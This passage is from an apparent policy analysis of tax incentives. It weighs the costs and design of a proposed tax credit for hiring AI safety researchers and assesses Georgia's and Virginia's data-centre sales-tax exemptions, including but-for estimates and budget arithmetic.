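This holds for a developer whose spending grows every year, but a developer with flat spending can do better by bunching two years of projects into a single year, as a data center operator could with its servers.

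Using the average of the previous three years as the base raises the marginal value of a 25 percent credit slightly, to 4.3 percent. The existing federal research credit lets companies choose between a 20 percent rate and a 14 percent rate (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, 2026). The 14 percent credit applies to spending above half the average of the previous three years, which makes it worth about 8.2 percent at the margin (author's calculation). It is worth more than the 25 percent credit because a smaller part of each extra dollar enters the future base.

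The credit keeps its full 25 percent incentive only if the developer cannot change its base. Congress could fix each developer's base at its spending in a year before the law, then adjust it by a formula that does not depend on the developer's later safety spending.

If a developer can claim both the safety credit and the existing research credit on the same salary, safety research always has a 25-point advantage over capability research. If the law makes companies choose one, safety research gets 25 percent while capability research gets up to 14 or 20 percent, so the advantage shrinks to between 5 and 11 points. Americans for Responsible Innovation says its credit should complement existing research incentives, which suggests companies could claim both.

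### Flat sums, shares of wages and credits for extra staff

A hiring credit can pay a fixed amount per job, a share of each salary, or a share of the salaries above a base. As an example of the first, suppose a developer employs 200 safety staff at $1 million each. Assume its demand elasticity is 0.5, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the cost of employing someone leads it to employ 0.5 percent more people. A credit of $20,000 per job cuts the cost by 2 percent, so the developer hires two more people, an increase of 1 percent. The government pays the credit on all 202 jobs, spending $4.04 million, or about $2 million for each extra hire (author's calculation).

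| Credit | Extra hires | Public cost a year | Cost per extra hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 for every job | 2 | $4.04 million | $2.02 million |
| 25% of every salary | 25 | $56.25 million | $2.25 million |
| 25% of salaries above a fixed base of 200 staff | 25 | $6.25 million | $250,000 |

With either of the first two credits, the government would spend more than twice what it would cost to employ the extra people itself. Raising the rate does not help, because hires and cost grow together. The cost per hire depends mainly on the elasticity. If it were 1 instead of 0.5, the $20,000 credit would bring in four people at about $1 million each.

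The incremental credit is much cheaper because it excludes the 200 people the developer already employs, but that saving depends on setting the base correctly. In March 2026, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Three of the companies said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own, and Anthropic objected that its total of 119 "materially understates" the number.

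A company negotiating its base would gain by undercounting its safety staff. If Anthropic employed 200 safety staff and its base were 119, a 25 percent credit on $1 million salaries would pay it $20.25 million a year for 81 people it already had (author's illustration). A law should require each developer to report its safety staff under the credit's own definition, with payroll records, before the base is set.

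A flat credit also favours lower-paid hires more than a share of wages does. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that a program manager on one of Meta's integrity teams can earn up to $209,000. A $20,000 credit covers nearly 10 percent of that salary but only 2 percent of a $1 million researcher's, so a developer would respond mostly by hiring junior or administrative staff. A low cap on a percentage credit creates the same problem. The proposed federal credit for AI training would pay 30 percent of costs up to $2,500 per employee, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. That may be enough for a short course, but it would cover only 0.25 percent of a $1 million salary.

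A credit set as a share of wages must define wages, because AI companies pay largely in stock. OpenAI advertised a safety research job in 2026 at $295,000 to $445,000, IBTimes UK reports. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $1.5 million for the average employee's stock pay. If a researcher earned $370,000 in salary and an average amount of stock, a 25 percent credit would be worth $92,500 if only salary counted and $467,500 if stock counted too (author's calculation). The salary-only credit would cover just 5 percent of the researcher's total pay. But if stock counted, the public cost would rise whenever the company's share price did, even if nobody did more safety work. Capping the pay that counts for each person, perhaps at $600,000, would make the government's cost predictable without pushing companies toward the lowest-paid jobs.

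### Who gains when researchers are scarce

These calculations assume that developers can hire as many researchers as they want at the going rate. If few qualified people are available, developers bid against each other, and part of the credit goes to higher pay.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used survey data on earnings and found that US federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists changes slowly, so extra funding can push up pay. Estimates that ignored this could overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50 percent. Higher pay also raised costs for companies that received no federal money, so some of them may have done less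 research.

The table applies the same idea to a 25 percent credit on every safety salary (author's calculation, using a straight-line approximation). Every developer gets the credit, and each employs 200 people at $1 million before the credit starts. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of available researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Extra hires per developer | Public cost per extra hire |
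|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply | None | 25 | $2.25 million |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5 | $4.8 million |
| 0.1 | 20.8% | 4.2 | $14.8 million |

In the last row, five-sixths of the credit goes to researchers as higher pay. An incremental credit would cost less, but scarcity would still limit how many people it brought in.

Current evidence suggests the supply of AI safety researchers is tight. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* cites Artur Balabanskyy, chief technology officer of TapForce, as saying that they are among the specialists large companies recruit most aggressively. AI salaries have risen 35 to 45 percent in two years, and jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or more. InternetUA reports that, according to LinkedIn's chief executive, AI safety vacancies rose 91 percent in a year. Vacancies measure demand, though,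 and LinkedIn's category includes policy and compliance jobs as well as research.

METR, a nonprofit that independently tests frontier models, offers more direct evidence. It had about 35 employees in 2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has since secured about $71 million in funding commitments.

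A credit for developers could make METR's problem worse. With a 25 percent credit, a developer could offer a researcher $667,000 at a net cost of $500,000. METR is a nonprofit, so an ordinary credit against income tax would not help it match the offer. If five METR researchers moved to the developer, the developer would report five new safety jobs, but the country would have no more safety researchers than before and METR would have lost one-seventh of its staff (author's illustration). Extending the credit to independent testers as a cash payment would put them on equal terms with developers, but it would also bid up salaries further.

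The credit could do better than the table's last row for two reasons. Higher pay may attract engineers from other fields over several years, so supply is probably more elastic in the long run. Frontier developers also employ thousands of people who could move to safety work without changing employer. Arbel is referring to such moves when he says that the credit would affect where a research director sends "the next team of engineers". Whether the credit leads to these moves depends on how much more a researcher is worth to the company in capability work. If the difference is $100,000 a year, a $250,000 credit is enough to change the decision. If it is $1 million, the credit will not change the decision, and the developer will still collect it for everyone already on the safety team.

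A hiring credit mostly adds to the demand for existing safety researchers, so public money may do more if it increases their number through fellowships and training grants for people not yet in the field. A government could start with training and introduce the credit as the first graduates look for work.

### What earlier hiring credits achieved

Governments have mostly used hiring credits to fight unemployment. In *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits* (2017), David Neumark and Diego Grijalva found that some kinds of American state credits raised employment around the Great Recession, including refundable credits, credits for hiring unemployed people, and credits that states could take back if companies missed their job targets. Some credits produced far more hiring than job growth because companies replaced workers and claimed the credit for the new ones.

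A safety credit could have the same weakness if it paid for each hire instead of for growth in staff. If 30 of a developer's 200 safety researchers leave in a year and it replaces them, a credit of $250,000 per hire would cost $7.5 million and add nobody (author's illustration). The finding about taking credits back supports a clawback for missed hiring targets. It is less relevant to repayment after an accident, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose, because a company controls its hiring much more directly than its accidents.

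The strongest evidence that a hiring credit can work comes from one that France introduced during the Great Recession for very small companies hiring low-paid workers. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2019) found that the credit clearly increased employment and had no effect on wages. In its simulations, much of this success depended on the credit being unexpected, temporary, and limited to jobs whose wages could not easily rise. A permanent credit for jobs with flexible pay would have cost much more per job created.

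A safety credit would have none of these features. Advocates have been discussing one since 2025, the American proposal would last ten years, and researchers negotiate their own pay. Developers that expect a credit also have a reason to delay hiring. If a company plans to hire 40 researchers in November at salaries of $1 million each and believes that an incremental credit will start in January, waiting two months could earn it $10 million a year (author's illustration). Setting the base date well before the bill is published removes that reward.

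France's research tax credit also shows how generous a credit for researchers can become. Until February 2025, it included a bonus for companies that gave new PhDs their first permanent job. For two years, the company could count the salary twice and add an overhead allowance of twice the salary. At the 30 percent credit rate, a PhD who cost €50,000 a year brought the company €60,000 of credit a year, so it could gain even if the hire produced nothing. The bonus required that the company's total research staff not fall. A safety credit could copy this condition to stop a developer from claiming for new hires while cutting its existing safety team.

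The Netherlands and Belgium subsidise researchers' wages through the payroll rather than through tax on company profits. Dutch employers with approved research projects hand over less of the wage tax they collect, and Belgian employers keep 80 percent of the income tax they withhold from researchers with qualifying degrees. Boris Lokshin and Pierre Mohnen found in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (2013) that the Dutch scheme raised researchers' pay, so it bought less research than its cost implied. In *Assessing the policy mix of public support to business R&D* (2017), Michel Dumont found that Belgian support became less effective when companies combined subsidies with several tax breaks. The Belgian finding is a reason for caution about adding a safety credit to the existing research credit and the immediate write-off for equipment.

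The payroll method would also work for American developers that owe no income tax. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and did not expect a profit before 2030, so it would have no income tax for an ordinary credit to reduce. A $10 million credit carried forward and used in full in 2030 would be worth $6.8 million in 2026 at a 10 percent discount rate. A 25 percent credit would then in effect be a 17 percent credit (author's calculation), and less if earlier losses delayed OpenAI's first tax bill further.

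Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, or letting developers sell it to companies that owe tax. A refund gives the developer the full $10 million, but lawmakers may dislike sending cash to a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. In a sale, the buyer keeps part of the credit's value. If the buyer pays 95 cents per dollar of credit, the government gives up $10 million and the developer receives $9.5 million (author's illustration).

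A payroll credit avoids both difficulties. A company that pays a researcher $1 million withholds roughly $300,000 in federal income tax, which is enough to cover a $250,000 credit even if the company loses money. The United States lets some small start-ups use their research credit against payroll taxes, up to $500,000 a year, so the IRS would not need a new method.

### The White House accord as a baseline

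On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December they gave themselves until December 31, 2026, to have a safety monitoring team in place and an outside auditor under contract. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. A credit for forming those teams would pay the companies for something they have already promised to do.

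The companies' promise does not show how many people they would have hired without a subsidy. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments and their deadlines, which include no minimum team size and no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could therefore comply with five people or with fifty. The accord creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though Trump called it morally binding. A company's promise is also weak evidence of what it will do, as OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for its superalignment team illustrates. A subsidy might keep some of these teams in place when budgets tighten.

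The accord also covers only part of what a safety credit would pay for. The internal team's job is to check that a company's controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they find. None of the listed commitments requires more research into new alignment methods. A credit that paid for such research and excluded the internal team would overlap less with the accord. Auditors would then have to watch for companies that put monitoring staff on registered research projects.

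For the jobs that remain, the cost of a credit depends on the date used to set the base. Suppose a developer had 100 safety staff before the accord, has 120 at the December deadline, and would have 150 by the end of 2027 without a credit. A 25 percent credit would lead it to employ 19 more than that, at $1 million each (author's calculation, assuming a demand elasticity of 0.5 and no rise in pay).

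| Base amount | Jobs that earn the credit | Public cost | Cost per extra hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, the staff before the accord | 69 | $17.2 million | $917,000 |
| 120, the staff at the deadline | 49 | $12.2 million | $650,000 |
| 150, the staff it would have had anyway | 19 | $4.7 million | $250,000 |

Setting the base at the deadline excludes the teams that companies have promised to form. But companies that learn this in advance have a reason to form the smallest team that satisfies the accord and hire everyone else in January. This base also doesn't account for growth that would have happened later in the year without the credit.

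A ratio handles growth better. If the developer had 3,000 employees before the accord, its 100 safety staff made up 3.3 percent of its workforce, and the law could set the base at that share of its current workforce. If the company grows to 4,500 people, the base rises to 150, and officials do not need to forecast its hiring (author's illustration). The company cannot lower the ratio later, and it gains nothing from delaying safety hires. It could lower its base by moving other staff to a subsidiary or a contractor, so the count should cover the whole corporate group and the contractors who do its research.

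This base would still be too low for a company that had planned to raise safety's share of its workforce, and the accord may have led all six companies to plan that. The law could add the size of each company's monitoring team to its base, counted when the board committee first reviews compliance, a review the companies aim to complete by January 31, 2027. Companies might then keep those teams small, but the accord's external auditors could report whether a team has enough people to do its job.

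The auditors may be hard to find, because six companies have agreed to hire them by the same date and METR, one of the best-known independent testers, was struggling to recruit. A safety credit that started in January 2027 would add to demand while the companies were competing for the same few specialists, so more of it would go into higher pay than if it started a year or two later.

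## Estimating how much investment a compute incentive caused

A hiring credit can exclude jobs that a company would have created anyway by paying only for hiring above a base amount. The data center exemptions in Georgia and Virginia have no base amount and waive the tax on every qualifying purchase, so officials have to estimate afterwards how much of the investment the exemptions caused. Georgia used 90 percent for this but-for share in 2022 and 30 percent in 2025.

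### Where the 90 percent came from

Georgia created its exemption in 2018. By 2022, so few companies had used it that confidentiality rules stopped the tax department from releasing any data. Hardee, Hill and Shepherd (2022) therefore relied on press releases, directories and industry interviews for *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a study by the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government for the state auditor. They could not measure Georgia's but-for share, so they assumed it was 90 percent, based on a Virginia study they called "highly rigorous".

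The Virginia figure came from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), which calculated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of data centers' operating costs over 20 years. The report then used a scale developed by Bartik, a researcher who studies business incentives, to convert that percentage into the share of activity the exemption caused, which it put at "up to 90 percent". It did not compare places with and without an exemption. JLARC warned that the method ignored other reasons for choosing a site, and said it lacked the information to estimate the full fiscal impact accurately.

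A scale that sets the but-for share, meaning the share of investment the incentive caused, by the size of the incentive gives a high share to any large incentive, even in a place like Northern Virginia that also offers cheap power and nearby federal customers.

Later reports dropped JLARC's caution. Hardee and colleagues reported "up to 90 percent" as 90 percent. The one-page summary for legislators, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2022), then said the Institute had "estimated" the figure for Georgia.

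Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the 90 percent estimate. Georgia waives a 4 percent state sales tax and local taxes that average 3.49 percent, which together cut the price of a server by about 7 percent. If the exemption caused 90 percent of data center activity, that discount made the industry ten times as large. If it caused 30 percent, the industry became about 1.4 times as large (author's calculation). A tenfold increase is conceivable if companies are choosing between nearly identical sites, but it needs much stronger evidence than a scale can provide.

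The 2022 study also forecast that the state would forgo about $50 million in 2025. The later estimate for that year was $474.2 million.

### How Georgia estimated 30 percent

By 2025, the tax department could supply information on 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) combined this information with a national database of data centers from Aterio, a real estate data company. They ran a fixed effects regression, which measures how an outcome changes with a policy after accounting for permanent differences between places.

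Suppose data centers employ 1,000 people in a state that adopts an exemption and 400 in a state that does not. Five years later, they employ 1,500 and 480. Because the first state started with more jobs, we compare growth rather than totals. Employment grew by 20 percent in the second state, and the same growth would have taken the first to 1,200. The other 300 jobs, or 20 percent of the 1,500, are the estimated effect of the exemption (author's illustration).

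A regression does this for many places at once and can also control for other things that change over time. Justice and Shepherd controlled for electricity prices, the availability of local workers, competing exemptions in neighbouring states, and wages in data processing and web hosting, which they used as a stand-in for data center wages.

The main remaining problem is that other things may have changed at about the same time as the exemption. Atlanta's data center market grew rapidly from 2020 to 2025, helped by its power supply and network connections. If those advantages became more important after 2018, the 30 percent estimate may include growth that they caused, which would make it too high. If states tend to adopt exemptions when they are losing projects, the estimate is biased downward.

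The outcome variable is also weak. Justice and Shepherd did not have employment figures for every data center in the country, so they estimated employment from floor area, applying the number of employees per 1,000 square feet in Georgia companies' applications to buildings elsewhere. The regression effectively measures the exemption's effect on building space rather than on jobs or spending.

This matters because the exemption mainly covers equipment. A 250,000-square-foot building might have 50 workers whether it contains $500 million of ordinary servers or $2 billion of AI chips. Both buildings would count equally in the regression, though the exemption is worth four times as much to the second (author's illustration). If the exemption leads companies to put more equipment in each building, the regression does not measure that effect.

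Using Georgia's staffing ratio for every state distorts the estimates less if data centers elsewhere always employ, for example, 20 percent more people per square foot, because fixed effects can absorb much of a constant difference. Fixed effects cannot correct for a ratio that changes over time, as it may when data centers get larger and hold more computing power per square foot.

Justice and Shepherd do not publish the regression's coefficients or a margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether the data would also fit a but-for share of 15 or 50 percent. Justice and Shepherd say that data limitations made other causal methods less reliable.

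The Georgia estimates also assume that the incentive caused 30 percent of investment in every year from 2018 to 2030, although the share probably changes. *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) estimates that Minnesota's share fell from 50 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2024 as other states competed for the same projects. If Georgia followed the same path, 30 percent is too low for the early years and too high for 2030. The Minnesota study does not independently confirm the Georgia figure, because the same researchers used a similar method.

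Even with these faults, the 30 percent estimate is better evidence than the 90 percent estimate, because it is based on what happened to data centers in places with and without exemptions.

### Georgia's accounts for 2025

The table gives fiscal 2025 results from the revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). The figures for jobs and recovered taxes include only the 30 percent that Justice and Shepherd attribute to the exemption.

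| Item | Construction | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sales tax forgone | | | $474.2 million |
| Other state taxes recovered | $34.6 million | $6.9 million | $41.5 million |
| Cost after recovered taxes | | | $432.7 million |
| Jobs | 8,505 | 1,641 | 10,146 |
| Cost per job | | | $42,646 |

Georgia's cost of about $42,600 per job is not directly comparable to the $500,000 or more per required job in Texas, because the Texas figure counts only permanent positions at the data center, while the Georgia total includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. About 84 percent of Georgia's jobs are in the construction category, so most will end when building does. A job that lasts through 2026 would be counted again in that year's total.

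Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia's data centers directly employed 1,873 people in 2025. If the exemption caused 30 percent of those jobs, it added 562, at a cost of about $770,000 per job for one year (author's calculation).

In the first version of its summary, released on Christmas Eve 2025, the auditor attributed 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operations jobs to the exemption. GPB (2026) reports that the auditor corrected the figures three weeks later without explaining the error. The original figures match the industry-wide totals before the reduction to 30 percent. Using them, each job would have appeared to cost less than $13,000 (author's calculation).

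The corrected summary also reports a "fiscal ROI" (return on investment) of 4 percent without defining the term. The state recovered $41.5 million on $474.2 million, or 8.8 percent. *Statutory Tax Incentive Evaluations*, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' comparison of the state's business tax breaks, puts the return at 9 cents per dollar. The 4 percent figure is therefore probably a mistake.

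### What the exemption cost the budget

The $432.7 million cost counts all of the $474.2 million as lost state revenue, including the tax on the 30 percent of activity that the exemption brought in. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge near the end of their study that whether revenue is "actually forgone" depends on the but-for share, yet their accounts subtract the full amount.

A simple formula corrects for this. It uses three quantities:

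- b is the but-for share.
- F is the sales tax due on all exempt purchases if none of them changed, or $474.2 million.
- E is the other state tax that all data center activity generates. The exemption's 30 percent generated $41.5 million, so E is $138.5 million.

With the exemption, the state collects E. Without it, only a share 1 − b of the activity remains, but that share pays both kinds of tax, so the state collects (1 − b)(E + F). The exemption's net effect on the budget is the difference:

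E − (1 − b)(E + F) = bE − (1 − b)F

The first term, bE, is the tax gained from activity that came because of the exemption. The second term is the sales tax lost on activity that would have come anyway. The net effect is zero when b = F/(E + F), which is about 0.77 for Georgia. The table shows the net effect for several but-for shares (author's calculation).

| But-for share | Tax gained | Tax lost | Net effect on the state budget |
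|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14 million | $427 million | −$413 million |
| 30% | $42 million | $332 million | −$290 million |
| 50% | $69 million | $237 million | −$168 million |
| 77% | $107 million | $107 million | About zero |
| 90% | $125 million | $47 million | +$77 million |

If the exemption caused 30 percent of the investment, the share used in the 2025 study, Georgia lost $290 million. That is about a third less than the official accounts imply, and works out to about $28,600 for each of 10,146 jobs. If the exemption caused 90 percent, as assumed in 2022, the state would have made money.

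The formula makes the missing margin of error less serious. The exemption costs Georgia money whether the but-for share is 20 or 40 percent. The true share would have to be more than two and a half times the estimate to reverse that conclusion.

The result assumes that the same share applies to buildings, equipment and other taxes. If the projects that came because of the exemption bought more equipment than the rest, Georgia lost less sales tax than the formula implies. The result also assumes that construction workers would otherwise have paid the state nothing. If they would have been building warehouses instead, E is too large. Cutting E in half would raise the break-even share from 77 to 87 percent (author's calculation). The formula also leaves out the cost of public services for new residents and businesses.

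It also leaves out the effect on local budgets, which is the strongest part of the industry's case. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the exemption moves tax revenue from the state to local governments, which collect property tax. Justice and Shepherd used four projects around Atlanta to describe a typical complex, worth about $2.28 billion, including $1.81 billion of equipment. Such a complex owes $33.6 million a year in property tax and pays $27.8 million after local tax breaks.

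If the complex buys its equipment once in five years and its taxable value stays the same, it pays $139 million in property tax over that time and avoids about $135 million in state and local sales tax. At a but-for share of 30 percent, the local government roughly breaks even and the state loses about $50 million. Together they break even at a share of about 49 percent (author's calculation, ignoring other taxes). The true break-even share is probably higher, because equipment loses taxable value as it ages.

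Kimm's argument therefore holds only for projects that would not have come without the incentive. The other 70 percent would have come anyway and paid property and sales tax.

### What ending the exemption would raise

A but-for share also helps officials forecast the revenue from repeal. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410 (LC 59 0344S)* (2026) covers a bill that would have ended Georgia's data center exemption and stopped data centers from using a second exemption for computer equipment. It estimates that in fiscal 2030 the state would gain $858.6 million if companies did not respond, or $601.0 million if activity fell by 30 percent.

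The lower figure omits the other taxes the state would lose on the activity that would disappear. Justice and Shepherd forecast those taxes at $86.5 million for 2030, so the gain would be closer to $515 million (author's calculation).

That 30 percent may be too high for the first years after a repeal, because a company can easily choose Tennessee for a new site but cannot move a finished building. The fiscal note assumes that companies replace a fifth of their equipment each year, and that replacements at existing sites make up 37 percent of exempt purchases in 2026. Companies would probably keep buying much of that replacement equipment, though over a longer period they could expand elsewhere.

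The second exemption would greatly reduce the effect of repealing only the data center exemption. It covers computer purchases of more than $15 million by companies in certain industries, including data centers, and lasts until the end of 2028. According to the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408 (LC 59 0253)* (2026), 82.4 percent of the purchases made under the data center exemption would also qualify for the second one. Ending only the data center exemption in January 2027 would therefore raise between $47.0 million and $67.1 million of state revenue in fiscal 2027, while ending both would raise between $364.7 million and $479.0 million.

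Without the data center exemption, most of the $474.2 million in the 2025 accounts would still have gone uncollected under the other exemption, so the −$290 million is best read as the combined effect of both exemptions on these purchases.

The amount of exempt spending is also uncertain. In February 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the governor's budget office had raised its estimate of forgone tax for the current fiscal year from about $327 million to $2.5 billion. The new figure covers both exemptions and includes local taxes, so it is not comparable with $474.2 million. At the average local rate, the state's share would be about $1.3 billion (author's calculation). An error that large can affect a budget more than a 10-point error in the but-for share.

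### Economic activity is not tax revenue

Georgia's studies also calculate how much economic activity the exemption creates. They use IMPLAN, an input–output model, which starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry in the state.

When a data center company pays a builder, the builder's own workforce is the direct effect. The builder buys concrete and hires electricians, which supports jobs at suppliers, the indirect effect. All of these workers then spend their wages at local shops and restaurants, the induced effect. If each dollar of spending leads to another 30 cents of spending in the state, the total is

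1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) = $1.43

per original dollar (author's illustration). IMPLAN does the same calculation with a separate ratio for each industry.

Justice and Shepherd entered $3.33 billion of construction for 2025 into an input–output model, which estimated 15,809 construction jobs, 4,954 jobs at suppliers and 7,587 jobs from workers' spending. They then multiplied the totals by 30 percent, the share they attributed to the exemption. That share has to come from outside the model, which cannot determine whether the exemption caused the construction.

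IMPLAN's results also depend on where the money is spent. Companies import most servers, so buying $1 billion of them does far less for Georgia than $1 billion of construction. Justice and Shepherd reduced the equipment figures for this reason. A standard input–output model also assumes that builders can hire more people without paying higher wages or taking workers from other projects, which is doubtful in a building boom. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to work on a data center, the model counts a new job even though the state has gained none.

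The main estimate is that each dollar of forgone revenue adds about $2.86 of value to Georgia's economy from 2018 to 2030. Value added is extra state GDP, mainly wages and profits. In 2025, the activity that the exemption caused added about $1.25 billion of value and $41.5 million of state tax, or 3.3 cents of tax per dollar of value (author's calculation). At that rate, each dollar of forgone revenue returns about 9 cents to the state budget.

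Most of the $2.86 is also a forecast. About 78 percent of the total value added falls between 2026 and 2030 (author's calculation) and depends on companies continuing to build at the current pace.

This ratio can change quickly. In Minnesota in 2013, at the peak of data center construction, each dollar of net forgone revenue came with about $12 of value added. In 2022, when Justice and Shepherd recorded no construction impact, it came with 21 cents, because companies were still buying tax-free equipment for buildings they had already finished (author's calculation from their figures). From 2013 to 2024 as a whole, the ratio was $0.98. Georgia's $2.86 largely reflects how much construction is going on.

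Justice and Shepherd compare the $2.86 with $1.32, the value added if the state collects a dollar and spends it on schools, health care and other services. The comparison assumes that the state could have collected the full $474.2 million. If the but-for share is 30 percent, the state would have been only $290 million better off without the incentive, and spending that amount would have added about $383 million of value (author's calculation).

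The exemption still produces more value added, as we would expect when the companies' own spending counts toward the total. But value added is a poor measure of how much Georgians gain, because it includes profits that go to owners in other states and wages for people who would otherwise have had another job. The marginal value of public funds, which divides the benefit to recipients by the net cost to the government, is a better comparison.

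### Virginia's more favourable results

The results of Virginia's evaluations look much better than Georgia's. JLARC's recent reports put the data center exemption at 84 jobs per $1 million of forgone tax and 48 cents of state revenue recovered per dollar, according to a column by Dwayne Yancey of Cardinal News. JLARC's 2019 evaluation found 155 jobs per $1 million, and Hardee and colleagues give its return as 72 cents per dollar.

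Yancey does not say which but-for share JLARC used for the newer results. If JLARC kept the 90 percent from 2019, the difference between the two states' results comes mostly from the assumed shares. The table shows Virginia's figures recalculated with Georgia's 30 percent (author's calculation).

| Evaluation | But-for share | Jobs per $1 million | State tax recovered per $1 | Jobs at a 30% share | Tax at a 30% share |
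|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2025 | 30% | 21 | 9 cents | 21 | 9 cents |
| Virginia, 2019 | 90% | 155 | 72 cents | 52 | 24 cents |
| Virginia, newer results | 90% if unchanged | 84 | 48 cents | 28 | 16 cents |

With the same share, the newer Virginia results are only moderately better than Georgia's. The fall from 155 jobs to 84 is harder to explain. Companies may now spend more on equipment for each building, which would raise the forgone tax without adding many jobs.

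Whether Virginia's exemption pays for itself also depends on the but-for share. Yancey concludes from the 48 cents that the state loses 52 cents on every dollar exempted. Like Georgia's accounts, this mistakenly counts tax that the state could never have collected. If 90 percent of activity came because of the exemption, Virginia lost only 10 cents of sales tax per dollar exempted and recovered 48, a net gain of 38 cents. If the share is 30 percent, it lost 70 cents and recovered 16, a net loss of 54 cents. Virginia breaks even at about 65 percent (author's calculation).

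JLARC's other evidence can't show how much investment the exemption caused. In 2019, data center representatives all said that the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. But they benefit from the exemption, and their answer doesn't show how often two sites' costs were that similar. JLARC also found that investment rose after Virginia extended the exemption to more companies, but cautioned that cloud computing was growing anyway.

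Another 90 percent figure for Virginia is easy to confuse with the but-for share. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) states that about 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption. Nearly every company will accept a tax break it qualifies for, so use could be this high even if the exemption caused no investment.

Other studies assume an extreme but-for share instead of estimating one. Justice and Shepherd point out that Good Jobs First appears to assume a share of zero when it adds up states' losses. At the other extreme, a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation found that each dollar of incentives returned $2.10 in state and local tax. If that includes tax from every data center in Ohio, the exemption must have caused about 32 percent of the investment to break even (author's calculation). Below that share, it would lose money even though the industry pays more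 than twice as much tax as it avoids.

### Getting a better estimate

Researchers could test the effect of an incentive better with recent changes in state law than with interviews or a general scale. In August 2025, Florida raised the minimum load for its data center exemption from 15 to 100 megawatts, according to Justice and Shepherd. Researchers could compare how many data centers of 15 to 100 megawatts companies propose in Florida and in states that kept their exemptions.

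Suppose Florida had 10 such proposals a year before the change and 6 afterwards, while the number in comparable states fell from 20 to 18. If Florida had followed the same trend, it would have had 9 proposals. Losing the exemption therefore prevented 3 of the 9, a but-for share of 33 percent (author's illustration). Researchers would also need to check for projects that companies had enlarged to just above 100 megawatts to qualify, which would exaggerate the fall.

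Georgia's own rules allow a similar comparison. Since 2022, a data center in a county of fewer than 30,000 people has needed $25 million of investment and five jobs to qualify for the exemption, compared with $250 million and 25 jobs in a county of more than 50,000. If the exemption strongly affects decisions, smaller projects should have become more common in small counties after the change. Few data centers have located in those counties, though, so the estimate would be imprecise.

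Any of these tests should use spending on equipment as well as floor area. Georgia requires data centers that use the exemption to file annual reports, but Justice and Shepherd had to estimate spending for some years because companies had not filed reports. Withholding the exemption from companies that fail to report would give the next study better data.

These comparisons measure an exemption's effect on investment in one state, not in the whole country. If Georgia and Tennessee each have a but-for share of 30 percent, ending both exemptions might reduce their combined investment by much less than 30 percent, because some of the projects each exemption attracted would otherwise have gone to the other state.

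### The federal write-off

The federal write-off applies in every state, so it has an effect only if it leads companies to buy equipment they would not otherwise buy, or to buy it sooner.

Based on the earlier figures, the write-off is worth about 2.6 percent of the price of chips to a profitable company. Its effect depends on how strongly companies respond to price. If a 1 percent fall in cost leads them to buy 1 percent more, investment rises by 2.6 percent and the but-for share is about 2.5 percent. If they respond five times as strongly, the share is about 11.5 percent. For the share to reach Georgia's 30 percent, companies would have to buy more than 16 percent extra for each 1 percent fall in cost (author's calculation).

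The write-off can be inexpensive even when the but-for share is low, because it costs the Treasury only about $1.4 million per $100 million of chips at a 4 percent interest rate. The cost per extra dollar of investment is about 55 cents in the first case and 12 cents in the second (author's calculation). These figures assume that suppliers can make more chips. If they cannot, companies with a tax advantage may bid up the price, which benefits the chipmakers.

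The growth of AI spending since 2025 does not show which case is closer to the truth. Congress restored the full write-off in July 2025, when companies were already spending heavily on AI, so comparing investment before and after the law would attribute much of the boom to the law. Lautz and colleagues forecast a very small economic effect, but their forecast does not measure what companies did.

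A better comparison is between types of equipment. The write-off lets companies take deductions several years earlier for some equipment, but barely changes the timing for equipment they could already deduct quickly. If the write-off increases investment, spending should rise more on the first kind. Computers are a weak test because companies can deduct more than half their cost in the first two years without the write-off.

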